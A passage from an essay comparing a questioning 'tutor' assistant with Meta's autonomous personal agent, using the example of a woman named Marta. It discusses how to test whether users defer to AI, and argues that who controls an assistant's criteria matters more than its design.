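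Researchers would also need to study people, because users may still defer to a model that follows every rule. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recorded people's ratings of an AI-made plan before and after prompts to think critically about it, including one about the plan's assumptions. The same approach could test for erotetic equilibrium. Researchers could have people make a decision with either an answer-giving assistant or a questioning one, then ask both groups the same new set of relevant questions and count how many people change their minds. If Koralus is right, fewer people should do so in the group that used the questioning assistant. Stubbornness would produce the same result, so some of the questions would have to contain good reasons to change.

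Outsiders can't use this method to test OpenAI's commitments, in the same document, about how it trains its models and what it allows them to be used for. To check those, they would need access to the company's records, or an auditor with that access.

### Personal agents and who controls them

Marta asks for Meta's agent only by installing it and connecting her accounts. After that, it can raise matters she never mentioned and have a reply ready before she has formed a view. The tutor, as in the job example, starts with something she wants to think about. It may then ask about things she would rather leave alone, which is partly the point of having a tutor.

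She would find the tutor easier to argue with than the agent. She can see the tutor's questions, and she can reject one or ask why it matters. The agent's recommendation comes at the end of a long process she didn't watch, and it becomes harder to contest once the agent has sent letters and paid deposits. She can't see what either assistant left out.

The agent might be surprisingly good at making her conclusions depend on her reasons. If the hospital emailed her about her father, an agent with access to her inbox could revise its advice before a tutor had heard the news. Advice that follows her reasons so closely doesn't replace her judgement, even if she no longer weighs them herself. The agent is much weaker on reasons that leave no trace in her accounts, such as what the Sunday lunches mean to her. The tutor gives her a chance to discover and state these, which is a good reason to prefer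 it for a decision like this one, but matters very little for paying the electricity bill.

Who sets the criteria depends more on who controls the assistant than on which design it uses. A company could run a tutor, pick its questions and change them overnight for every user. Marta could run a constant agent on her own computer, using an open model, and decide for herself how it should weigh money against family. Koralus's proposal protects her from central control by making her the assistant's owner, not by having it ask questions.

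Meta's agent, by contrast, can be personal to Marta in nearly every respect while Meta controls its criteria. It may work towards her goals, use a voice she picked and keep her data private even from Meta. Meta would still decide how it infers her goals, when it interrupts her, and how strongly it favours action over inaction. The private mode would limit what Meta can learn about her, but it wouldn't stop an update from changing the advice that she and millions of others receive the next day. To control the criteria herself, she would need to be able to inspect and change them, refuse updates, and take her agent's memory to another company.
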